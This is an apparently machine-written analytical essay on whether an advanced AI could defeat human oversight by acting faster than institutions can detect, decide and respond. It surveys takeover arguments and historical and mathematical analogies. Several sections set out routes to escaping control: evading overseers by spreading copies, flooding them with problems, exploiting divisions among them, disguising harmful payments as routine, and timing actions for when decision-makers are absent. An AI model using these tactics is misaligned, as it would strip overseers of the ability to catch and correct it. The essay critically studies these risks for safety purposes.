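# Could an advanced AI defeat human oversight by outpacing institutional decision cycles?

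## The question and the terms it needs

Oversight of artificial intelligence is the ability of people and institutions to notice what an AI system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. The overseers of an advanced AI are its developer's staff and leaders, outside evaluators, regulators and governments. Together they have far more money, legal power and physical force than the system does, but they need time to meet, get approvals and sleep. Could an AI that could not overpower them still escape or defeat them by acting faster than they can notice, understand, decide and respond, until they fall behind events or stop acting together?

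The question has become practical because of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take sequences of actions with little or no human direction of each step. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some losses of control could happen faster than human decision cycles. OpenAI, whose agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, concluded that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

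### A loop with five delays

People who oversee something that keeps changing repeatedly observe it, interpret what they see, decide what to do, act, and check the result. A *decision cycle* is this repeated sequence, including the time it takes. The best-known version is the observe-orient-decide-act loop of US Air Force officer John Boyd. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases its version (sensing, decision-making, intervention) on cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things.

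Institutions often have such loops nested inside one another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a radiologist who overrides a wrong output from a diagnostic system and also reports the pattern of errors to other overseers, such as the developer. The radiologist's loop might take minutes, while the developer's might take weeks.

Human oversight ordinarily involves five delays. Overseers need time to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the action needs time to take effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four steps: detect, understand, decide and intervene. It helps to separate the time needed to intervene from the time the intervention needs to take effect, because an order to halt thousands of machines can take a minute to send and an hour to work. In some cases the steps may overlap, or an automatic limit can act before anyone understands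 the problem.

Their sum is the *response time*, which runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until the overseers' action takes effect. The *window* runs from the same sign until nobody can prevent or undo the harm any longer. As far as timing goes, oversight works only if

*detecting + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect < window*

Both clocks start when a sign becomes detectable, whether or not anyone has detected it, so an alert that sits unread for a day uses up a day of the window.

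*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes much the same comparison. It divides the decision window by the time a competent person needs for review, and rules out human approval of each action when the window is shorter than the review time. If an action cannot be undone, the window may close as soon as the agent acts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for real-time intervention in such cases, including a request for confirmation before the agent proceeds.

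An invented example shows how these delays add up. A bank lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and one evening the agent starts sending money where it should not. Payments become final after 6 hours. A clerk notices after 10 minutes, and the security team takes another 40 to work out what is happening. Only one executive may suspend payments, and she is on a long flight, so the decision takes 7 hours. Giving the order takes 5 minutes, and the systems take 15 more to stop. The payments stop after a total of 8 hours 10 minutes, more than two hours too late to recover the first of them.

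Even if the bank cut the other four delays to nothing, it would still lose, because the seven-hour wait for a decision is longer than the six hours it has. If it kept those delays but let a deputy decide in 30 minutes, the total would fall to 1 hour 40 minutes, leaving over four hours to spare even though the agent works at the same speed.

Real delays can follow this pattern too. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring three lags: from an agent's action to the automated monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to remedy. They illustrate these with a case OpenAI disclosed. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that, so a faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

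Overseers can meet the condition and still oversee badly, because they can save time by not trying to understand what they approve. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, without examining how the system had classified anyone. Those approvals provided very little oversight, even though they were quick enough for almost any window.

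The condition also covers only one event at a time, but overseers usually face a stream of them. *Tempo* is the rate at which one side creates new situations that the other must respond to. Chin and colleagues point out that a company that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request may miss the legal deadline when a thousand arrive together. They treat this as a shortage of "variety", the cybernetician Ross Ashby's term for a system's capacity to cope with the demands of its environment. Slowness is also a shortage of variety. For example, a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot keep a room warm, however powerful the heater is.

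*Coherence* is the degree to which the parts of an organisation share an understanding of events and act in support of each other. The bank has little coherence if the security team cuts off the agent's access while the payments team restores it because angry suppliers have complained.

### Control, and losing it

The feared outcome is usually called "loss of control", but there is no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that some definitions focus on control and others on oversight, and that they differ on whether people could regain it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term narrowly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel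 on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, defines it more broadly in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. Its definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Pistillo and colleagues also include temporary losses of control.

The choice of definition matters for an argument about speed. Under the UN panel's definition, an AI that repeatedly finishes harmful acts while its overseers are still deliberating has escaped control. Under the stricter one it has not, unless it also does something that makes regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher bases a scheme for emergency planning on the difference between these two outcomes. If regaining control is extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the system and removing the threat. If it is impossible,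 only measures taken beforehand can help. The claim that speed alone could permanently defeat institutions therefore needs much more evidence than the claim that an AI can temporarily outpace them.

Chin and colleagues complain that this literature seldom defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it.

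*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes time in its definition of control. Identifiable people and institutions have control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". The paper separates technical control, which is whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Outpacing is a failure of institutional control, in which people can stop the system but don't do so soon enough.

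### Other ways for oversight to fail

An AI *overpowers* its overseers if they see the trouble and decide in time, but nothing they can do is strong enough. The simplest test for telling this apart from outpacing is whether more time would help the overseers, since it would help only if they were outpaced. Outpacing does not require a hostile AI. Gruetzemacher's "accidental" losses of control include groups of AI systems that interact too fast for people to step in when something fails.

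Overseers can also give control away. Pistillo and colleagues use the word "handoff" for the way AI companies delegate their own research to AI agents. The companies hand over first the work, then the review of the work, then the decisions, until no person remains in the loop. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the main danger, and argue that organisations surrender control "one delegation at a time". When reliance on AI for important decisions undermines human control in this way, Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control. The AI doesn't have to outpace the overseers, because they consent to every step. Much of the motive for delegating is still speed. Pistillo and colleagues cite the developer Anthropic's report that sessions of its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company in a hurry will be tempted to avoid that wait by no longer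 requiring the input.

Deception is harder to distinguish from outpacing. Bengio and colleagues define it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own aims and actions. In the bank example, with the deputy on duty and a response time of 1 hour 40 minutes, suppose the agent labels the payments as routine. The clerk sees nothing odd, and an accountant finds the deception the next morning when comparing the books, nine hours after the first false entry. Detection now takes nine hours instead of 10 minutes. An ordinary check was enough to expose the lie, but it only had to last six hours, so the bank would lose even if everything after detection took no time.

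One way to decide whether such a case is deception or outpacing is to ask whether the same people, with the same records, would have found out before the harm was final if they had had more time. In the bank they would have, so the lie worked by delaying them, and the loss counts as outpacing. If they would never have found out, speed doesn't explain the loss, and if the lie leaves no detectable sign, neither clock starts. The UN panel's worry about the 2026 incident is partly about this second kind of case. It called the problem "not only a question of speed", because agents may come to understand the safeguards and plan around them.

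### Late, or no longer one body

*Lag*, the milder result of being outpaced, means that overseers act correctly but late. Safety engineers treat this as a distinct fault. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies one of their methods to AI, lists acting at the wrong time separately from failing to act, acting without need, and keeping a measure in place for the wrong length of time. A late stop may still prevent further damage, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes, but it doesn't undo the earlier consequences.

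*Collapse* means that the overseers stop acting as one body. Chin and colleagues describe a company in which one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output. Both serve real goals of the company, and both may act promptly. A lagging institution can speed up by shortening its slow step, but a collapsed one has no such step. Greater speed may even do harm, since the bank's two quarrelling teams would only switch the agent's access off and on more often.

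### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the argument that an AI could defeat stronger overseers by speed comes down to four claims.

1. An AI can complete decisive steps within the overseers' response time.
2. Pressure of this kind makes overseers incoherent as well as late.
3. The overseers then cannot use their superior resources before the window closes.
4. No available design removes the gap.

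The key word in premise 1 is "decisive". An agent can do a great many things in eight hours, but overseers can reverse most of them later. For the premise to hold, the agent must either take a quick step that is very hard to undo or cause harm that grows while the overseers deliberate. The AI does not have to be especially fast, since a long flight left enough time in the bank example.

The argument can hold without premise 2, because overseers can lose everything by responding too late once. The premise matters in a longer contest, where an AI that could not have won the first exchange might win the tenth if pressure lengthens the overseers' response time. Whether organisations slow down under pressure is an empirical question that people can study without any AI.

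Premise 3, which links responding late to being defeated, is easy to accept too quickly. Gruetzemacher's list of last-resort measures includes shutting down computing infrastructure, networks and power. If overseers still have those powers after the AI's first success, they can use them the next day and accept the disruption. The window in premise 3 must therefore close only when superior resources can no longer restore control. Losing some money or data by the deadline does not show that this has happened.

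Premise 4 is the most vulnerable, because a single design that works in the relevant cases would refute it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses the timing objection. It considers a coding agent that schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues its own aims, and whose code might reach a product before anyone shuts the agent down. It proposes holding back everything the agent writes until it passes review, so that the timing depends on the pipeline rather than on how quickly a person reacts.

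That reply is good but incomplete. The same work concedes that some detections will come after the code has gone in, and prescribes quarantine for them, in which engineers trace whatever the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, remove it from every build and check it again. They can do this with code, but they could not do it with the bank's payments once those were final. A gate also makes the agent wait, and that delay is what pushes companies towards handoff.

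## How an AI might win by speed, as the argument has been made

No author argues for all four premises. Most writing on fast AI defends the first, that an AI can complete decisive steps before its overseers can respond, and much of it assumes the third without argument.

### Fast minds and slow masters

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In Vinge's thought experiment, a person is locked in a house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

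At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. If they spend a weekend considering one suggestion, the prisoner has more than 5,000 years to prepare the next. This gives some support to premise 1, but only for a mind that can make use of the time. Vinge saw this problem, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. He didn't discuss another problem, which is that nothing happens in the house until the masters act on the advice, so they can take as long as they like. They lose because the prisoner outwits them, and more time might not help.

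The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the question to society as a whole in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "takeoff" to mean the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which is long enough to create new laws and agencies. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people can rely only on what they prepared beforehand. This is premise 1 on the largest scale, but the AI may be stronger than its overseers by the end of a takeoff, so it would need speed only to protect itself until then.

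The physicist Anthony Aguirre offers the most developed comparison in *Control Inversion* (2025), which imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of a rapidly expanding company. That ratio implies that the staff live through two days during the executive's one-hour meeting, almost 17 days while the executive sleeps for eight hours, and nearly two years during a fortnight's holiday. If the board meets every three months, the staff wait more than 12 years between meetings.

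An executive in this position can't read what the staff write and has to rely on their summaries. An order that takes a day to prepare arrives 50 days late by the company's clock. Loyal employees then have to guess what the executive would want now, and others start to treat the orders as an obstacle. Aguirre attributes the trouble to limited bandwidth, the difference in speed and diverging goals, which together make control "tenuous at best".

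*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), goes further, comparing a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) It argues that even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the two differ too much in speed and range of action for "control" to mean anything.

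The slow executive analogy shows why someone might fail to run a company, but it shows less convincingly why they would fail to close it. Aguirre counts five properties as meaningful control: understanding the system, changing its goals, setting limits on its behaviour, overriding its decisions and shutting it down in an emergency. The executive clearly loses understanding of the company and can rarely override a decision in time. But the executive can set limits in advance, and can close the company without keeping up with it. The main danger is that staff who hear about the closure have 50 days to prevent it for every day the executive hesitates. Whether they can prevent it depends on their access and powers, and we can't infer those from the ratio of speeds.

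On premise 4, that no available design removes the gap, Aguirre is more optimistic than the analogy suggests. He accepts that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care, might be controllable in theory. The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* also calls for hard caps on computation, partly to keep AI from operating too quickly. If such caps would work, premise 4 is false as a claim about what is possible, but it could still be true as a prediction of what competing companies and governments will do, which is the point Aguirre stresses most.

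The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts a company like Aguirre's inside a fictional AI developer. By September 2027 in the story, 300,000 copies of its best model are thinking about 50 times faster than people, so each does about a year's thinking every week. Human staff have been working shifts around the clock for months, and wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. Even with an earlier model, people needed several days to double-check what it did in one. If checking a day's work takes three days, a team that starts with no backlog has 20 days of checking left after ten days. The developer has a weaker AI help with the checking, which keeps the workload manageable but widens the gap in ability between supervisor and supervised.

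This is a guess about the future, and its stated uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. For this question, the dates matter less than where speed enters the scenario.

The people in the scenario have months to stop the AI. They see warning signs but carry on because they are racing China. The scenario also has a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That proposal makes sense only if institutions, though slow, can still delay the technology.

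### A fast world with slow institutions

Speed can also cause trouble when the AI isn't working against anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

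If people and institutions sped up as much as technology, history would merely run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second version, in which the century keeps its normal length but everyone is awake for only 1 hour 40 minutes a day. Technology advances as before, but people have a tenth of the time to learn about it, argue and decide.

They think something like this is likely. They estimate that the total research effort of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once the two are about equal, AI would soon be doing nearly all the research. Progress would speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

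The thought experiment about tempo gives a reason to expect worse decisions, which partly supports premise 2, but it doesn't show that institutions would become incoherent. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that some decisions made in a hurry, such as who may claim resources in space, would be hard to reverse. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

An obvious response is to let AI make more decisions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) describes how this could eventually lead people to lose control of the future, since they will hand AI most decisions if it decides better, more cheaply or faster than they do. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that when humans and machines share control, the humans can't keep up and eventually stop contributing, whether or not anyone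 formally removes them.

The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people don't generally lose power by owning software far better than they are. Anti-lock brakes, for example, act faster than any driver and leave the driver in charge. This is a good reply for software with one narrow job, but it is less reassuring about agents that also choose what to do next.

### Evasion

An AI evades its overseers if it spreads to machines they don't control, or hides on those they do, before anyone with authority decides to stop it. It needs somewhere to run, access to that place, and a continuing supply of computing power. A developer can halt its own machines, but it needs help from other companies and perhaps other governments to stop copies elsewhere, and each has its own decision cycle. Evasion fits premise 3 well because the overseers lose the means of regaining control.

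*AI 2027* illustrates the timing with a theft, although the thieves are Chinese spies rather than an AI. An AI monitor notices an unusual transfer early one morning and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. But the active part of the theft takes less than two hours, and despite the quick detection, China has the model by the time the government responds.

An escaped AI would still have to survive. The safety team in the story believes that its model might survive outside the company, but the authors say it is doubtful how well it would do as the weeks passed. Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, which should make large concentrations of them easier to trace. If an escaped AI has to stay small to avoid notice, its overseers have time to search for it.

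An AI may also have to wait for people. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that compulsory authorisation delays slow the most capable agents disproportionately. Suppose a project takes people 300 days of work and 30 days of waiting for permits. An AI that works 50 times faster finishes the work in six days but still waits 30, so the whole project goes only about nine times faster. The paper accepts that this protection is weak in purely digital settings, such as automated money transfers or changes to cloud systems that require only valid credentials. Much of an AI's attempt to evade oversight would happen in such settings.

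### Saturation

Saturation means that more problems arise at once than the overseers can rank. To cause it, the AI needs to be active in many places and create problems that nobody can safely ignore before investigating them, but it doesn't need to be well hidden or especially clever. The overseers first lose track of which problems matter most, and then they fall behind. If a team can clear 30 alerts an hour but receives 40, it has a backlog of 120 after 12 hours. The next alert then waits four hours, even though the team is working as fast as before.

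Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, described a society-wide version in his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his scenario, people depend on many automated systems, and a local shock, such as a war or natural disaster, pushes a few of them outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures worsen the disturbance and cause more systems to fail, until people can't recover. Christiano had raised the underlying worry in 2014, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, saying that people will find it harder to control events directly once machines do nearly all productive work, including management.

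If the failures were linked this way, that would strongly support premises 2 and 3, but the essay describes a possibility and doesn't measure how closely real systems depend on each other.

Overseers can avoid saturation if one action deals with many problems. A company that can't work out which of its agents is misbehaving can suspend all of them and accept the lost work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that people may increasingly set objectives, operating limits and procedures for intervention instead of reviewing each decision. A flood of individual actions would then do less to overwhelm them. A flood is also conspicuous, so causing one would be risky for an AI that depends on hiding. Christiano's case is harder, because suspending everything would switch off the systems that people need in order to recover.

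### Division

Overseers who together have enough time and power can still fail because their knowledge and powers are divided among them. In *AI 2027*, the president and a few dozen officials know what the leading developer's models can do. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't, because the developer promised to share models only before "deployment", which it takes to mean external release. Rival companies want immediate regulation, but the developer has the president's support. A small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, while most of the government concentrates on winning the race.

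To exploit these divisions, which it did not cause, the AI needs only to act before the different bodies share information, although it could do more damage by giving each of them a different account. The overseers can then no longer combine their powers. Division matters less if one body can act alone. If a data centre's operator may cut the power on its own authority, for example, arguments between ministries won't delay the shutdown.

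Kokotajlo's earlier *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) looks at historical cases in which small forces defeated much larger states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor at a meeting. The emperor's nearby forces backed away, probably in part because they feared for his life. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need an overwhelming advantage either, and suggests picturing people with AI advisers fighting other people rather than humans fighting robots.

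The hostage-taking is the best evidence here for premise 3, because a much stronger army did nothing when its decisions depended on one captive. But the conquests are poor evidence that speed wins. Cortés needed two years, and in 1520 the people of the capital recovered from the first shock and drove his men out with heavy losses. Cortés returned for the final assault with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so he was no longer leading a small force.

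The historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquistadors' native allies vastly outnumbered them, and that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Restall also rejects the idea that weapons explain everything. The first of the five factors he offers instead is epidemic disease, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, 2004) complained that Restall was attacking myths few readers still believed. Kokotajlo doesn't rely on the crudest of those myths, and he gives diplomacy and local allies a large part in his account.

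The objection about disease is harder to answer. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, at first conceded that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best reply is the Portuguese case, in which he says neither plague nor civil war played a part. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, and he took years to get them. The three cases suggest that the side with more resources can fail to use them or lose them to its opponent, but not that this happens within hours. An AI that copied Cortés would also have to find human factions willing to help it.

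### Whether the AI has to intend it

An AI could seek power without being given a hostile goal. Aguirre's examples of goals that could lead to this are "make lots of money" and "reduce pollution". Companies that pursue profit often seek political influence and become secretive because influence and secrecy help them make money, and he expects capable AI systems to do similar things much faster.

Lag requires even less than that, since the agent in the bank example could have sent the payments to the wrong place through a simple error, and the bank would have been just as late. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some control because of AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for such losses has long existed.

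Saturation and division can both happen by accident. Accidental evasion is harder to imagine, although an agent might copy itself to more machines just to finish a job sooner. Intent matters more once the overseers start to respond. An AI that is trying to avoid them can wait to act until the bank's executive boards her flight, and can change its plans when someone notices. An AI that is only making mistakes won't resist an order to stop, so even a late order may restore control.

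Premises 1 and 2 can therefore hold without any intent. Premise 3 is much harder to establish without it, unless the first harm is irreversible or people depend on the system too heavily to switch it off. Aguirre expects this dependence to develop through delegation, as people defer to advice that keeps proving good. By then they might have plenty of time to stop the AI and still decide that they can't do without it.

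## Getting inside an opponent's decision cycle

The idea that a weaker side can win by acting faster owes most to John Boyd, the fighter pilot who devised the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. Boyd wrote very little and spent much of his retirement giving a set of briefings that grew to 15 hours. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), published two decades after he died, collects the slides.

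Boyd began with aerial combat, in which a pilot who abruptly switches manoeuvres can make a pursuer overshoot. He saw the same pattern in Germany's defeat of France in 1940, in the Korean War's air battles between American F-86s and Soviet-built MiG-15s, and in Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe.

### From a stale picture to collapse

Orientation is the step in which people interpret what they observe. Boyd thought it the most important of the four steps because it shapes the other three, guiding what people look for and limiting the options they choose among. Genes, culture, past experience and present circumstances all influence how people orient, so two people can interpret the same event differently.

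In the bank example, the staff can correctly understand what the agent is doing, but that understanding can be out of date by the time they act. Suppose the deputy is on duty, so the bank can block a suspicious account 1 hour 40 minutes after the first sign of trouble. If the agent now sends money to each account for only an hour before switching to another, every block takes effect 40 minutes after the agent has moved on.

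So far the bank has only been late, but Boyd expected delay to lead to worse problems, because people try to explain why their actions failed. The security team might decide that the blocking system is broken, while the payments team suspects that a colleague is tipping off a thief. Boyd called the gap between what people expect and what they must react to a "mismatch", and thought that repeated mismatches cause doubt and then mistrust.

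In Boyd's theory, mistrust does the most damage. He believed that organisations act quickly when their members understand events in the same way and trust each other, because they can then cooperate without explaining everything. Without that trust, they have to check and explain everything, and their attention shifts from outside events to the organisation itself. Boyd warned that a command system that makes people look inward "comes unglued".

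One of Boyd's slides lists the effects as "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, interprets this list as a spiral in which each stage leads to the next and recovery gets harder. Boyd didn't call it a spiral himself. Price also stresses that Boyd preferred to attack the connections between the parts of an organisation, which are often easier to reach than the parts themselves. For overseers of AI, those connections would include the arrangements for a developer's security team to warn its leaders, and for those leaders to warn a government.

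### The shorter loop doesn't always win

The popular version of the theory leaves most of this out. Tom Kratman's *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles* quotes a footnote from the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which attributes to Boyd the claim that whoever consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with each cycle. The slower side reacts less and less effectively until events overcome it.

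A speed advantage alone doesn't make the slower side's position worse over time. Suppose one side takes 10 minutes per cycle and the other takes 15. After an hour they have completed six and four cycles respectively, and after three hours 18 and 12, so the faster side's lead in completed cycles grows. But if the slower side gathers new information at the start of every cycle, that information is always 15 minutes old when it acts. Its position gets worse only if something else accumulates, such as damage, unfinished work or mistrust. Boyd's account of orientation and trust supplies one such factor, and the footnote's argument depends on it.

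Boyd is partly responsible for the popular version, since he recommended working at a faster tempo than the adversary and concluded from air combat that "he who can handle the quickest rate of change survives". But he also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to chaos. Price cites the strategist Frans Osinga, who rejects the idea that faster command is the essence of the theory, and adds that a slower side can also hold the initiative. Insurgents, for example, may act rarely and outlast their enemy.

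Writing about AI still emphasizes speed. In 2017 the retired US Marine general John Allen and the technologist Amir Husain used "hyperwar" for conflict in which machines go through nearly the whole loop without human decisions. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the traditional source of military advantage as going through the four steps "more skillfully and rapidly" than an adversary. Including skill brings this description closer to Boyd's view, because a skilful side may do better by taking longer to orient.

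### Is there a loop to get inside?

The British officer Jim Storr objected that armies don't work in loops. If a division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, its loop should last at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. He thought this was because armies observe, orient and act continuously and decide only occasionally.

A defence of Boyd in Armed Forces Journal replies that in the full diagram the arrows run both ways, orientation never stops, and one step need not end before the next begins. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was talking about operating inside the loop by the mid-1970s and still described its steps as a simple sequence in 1989. He drew the full diagram only for his last briefing, in the early 1990s. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* explains that in this version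 orientation also guides action directly, so people can act on a practised response without a separate decision.

If this is right, Boyd's defenders can answer Storr only by giving up the idea that an organisation has a single cycle time for a rival to beat. They can still claim that responding to any particular event takes some time. Many overseers also work in the kind of loop that Storr said armies don't have, because their rules require one step to finish before the next starts. The bank's staff can watch the payments continuously, but they can't suspend them until someone with authority decides. Armies avoid some of this waiting through mission command, in which commanders set the aim and let subordinates choose the method.

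*Rethinking OODA* (2009), a different objection from psychologists, argues that the loop has fallen behind theories of human cognition. It proposes a loop that starts from people's mental model of their plan, which they criticise, compare with events and adapt. This challenges Boyd's four steps more than the importance of orientation, which also concerns people's models of the world.

### Boyd's history

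The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* also reports that some scholars doubt that lessons from air combat apply to whole wars, and that one critic called Boyd a "blind strategist" who relied on a fraudulent reading of history.

The slides reveal a problem with the evidence, though they don't settle the charge of fraud. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017), a sympathetic guide to the theory, reproduces Boyd's lists of results. They include 12 successful blitzkriegs and five unsuccessful ones, and the same numbers of guerrilla campaigns, so Boyd didn't hide failures. But the lists don't compare fast armies with slow ones of similar strength, so they can't show how much speed contributed. The successes include the Soviet attack on Manchuria in 1945, when Japan was already close to defeat, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which the Czechoslovak army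 did not resist.

Boyd counts Germany's campaigns against the Soviet Union in 1941, summer 1942 and early 1943 as successes, and those of the first two winters and summer 1943 as failures. Germany repeatedly threw a larger opponent into confusion and still lost, because the opponent had the time, space and resources to recover. For an argument about AI facing stronger overseers, Germany's defeat is at least as important as its quick victories.

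Boyd's defenders can reply that he never meant the briefings as doctrine. Richards quotes him advising anyone who starts treating them as dogma to burn them. This fairly defends Boyd's intentions, but the theory still lacks a systematic test.

### Two rival sets of clocks

Two Australian defence scientists have put a similar contest into equations. Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015), in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, adapted a model of synchronisation that other researchers have used to study how an audience's applause falls into rhythm. There are two rival organisations, Blue and Red. Each member is like the hand of a clock, and one full turn is one decision cycle. For member *i* of Blue,

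dβᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(βⱼ − βᵢ) + ζ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ sin(ρⱼ + φ − βᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| βᵢ, ρⱼ | how far member *i* of Blue, or member *j* of Red, has got round the cycle |
| ωᵢ | the speed at which member *i* would go round alone |
| Bᵢⱼ, Mᵢⱼ | 1 if a link joins the two members, otherwise 0 (B within Blue, M between Blue and Red) |
| σ | how strongly colleagues adjust to each other |
| ζ | how strongly members respond to their rivals |
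| φ | the lead over Red that Blue aims for |

The left side is the member's current speed. The first sum pulls the member into step with colleagues, and the second pulls the member towards a point φ ahead of the rivals. Red has a matching equation with its own speeds, internal coupling and target lead. To succeed, a side must keep its own members in step and stay close to its intended lead.

In the worked example, each side has 21 members, 16 of whom face a counterpart on the other side. Blue is a hierarchy and Red is a random network. Red's average speed is about 10% higher (0.551 against 0.503), so Red would repeatedly get a full cycle ahead of Blue if neither side responded to the other. Blue has far stronger internal coupling (8 against 0.5), partly because a hierarchy has fewer links and is harder to synchronise.

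Red gains little from its extra speed once the sides respond to each other. If neither side aims for a lead and both stay in step internally, the sine of Red's lead is roughly the difference in average speed divided by the combined pull between the sides. When ζ is 0.4, that is 0.048 divided by 0.61, so Red leads by only about 1.3% of a cycle. Red would have to be more than twice as fast to break away and lap Blue.

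Although Blue is slower, it can do better than this by aiming for a lead. If Red doesn't aim for one, Blue's best target is about 41% of a cycle, which produces a lead of about a sixth of a cycle. Aiming higher shrinks the lead, and at a target of just under half a cycle, Blue can no longer hold its position and falls behind.

In a second example, both sides aim for the same lead, and Kalloniatis and Zuparic gradually increase ζ. The 16 members of Red who face Blue synchronise with their opponents, while the other five drift away from them and from each other. Once ζ passes 4.2, more than eight times the strength of Red's internal coupling, those five no longer form a coherent group. Blue stays together throughout. Red, the faster side, fragments because its members respond more to their opponents than to their colleagues.

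Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, connect these clocks to Boyd's loop and to losses in battle. They multiply a side's physical effectiveness by an organisational score:

*score = synchrony × (1 + sin(lead)) / 2*

Synchrony is 1 if all members are at the same point in the cycle and 0 if they are spread evenly around it. With a lead of a twelfth of a cycle, the timing part of the score is 0.75 for the side ahead and 0.25 for the side behind. If the leader's synchrony falls to 0.3 while the other side's is perfect, the scores become 0.225 and 0.25, so the side behind is slightly more effective. Poor enough coordination was bound to cancel the lead because Ahern and colleagues chose to multiply timing by synchrony, which is an assumption rather than a finding about armies.

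The choice of a cycle matters even more for AI. On a clock face, a side exactly one lap ahead looks level. If an AI went round 50 times while its overseers went round once, the formula would show its lead repeatedly rising and falling, and its advantage would average out to almost nothing. Kalloniatis and Zuparic intended something like this, since they assume no benefit in continually lapping an adversary. That assumption may be sensible for two armies of similar speed, but an AI that took 50 irreversible steps during one of its overseers' cycles would benefit a great deal.

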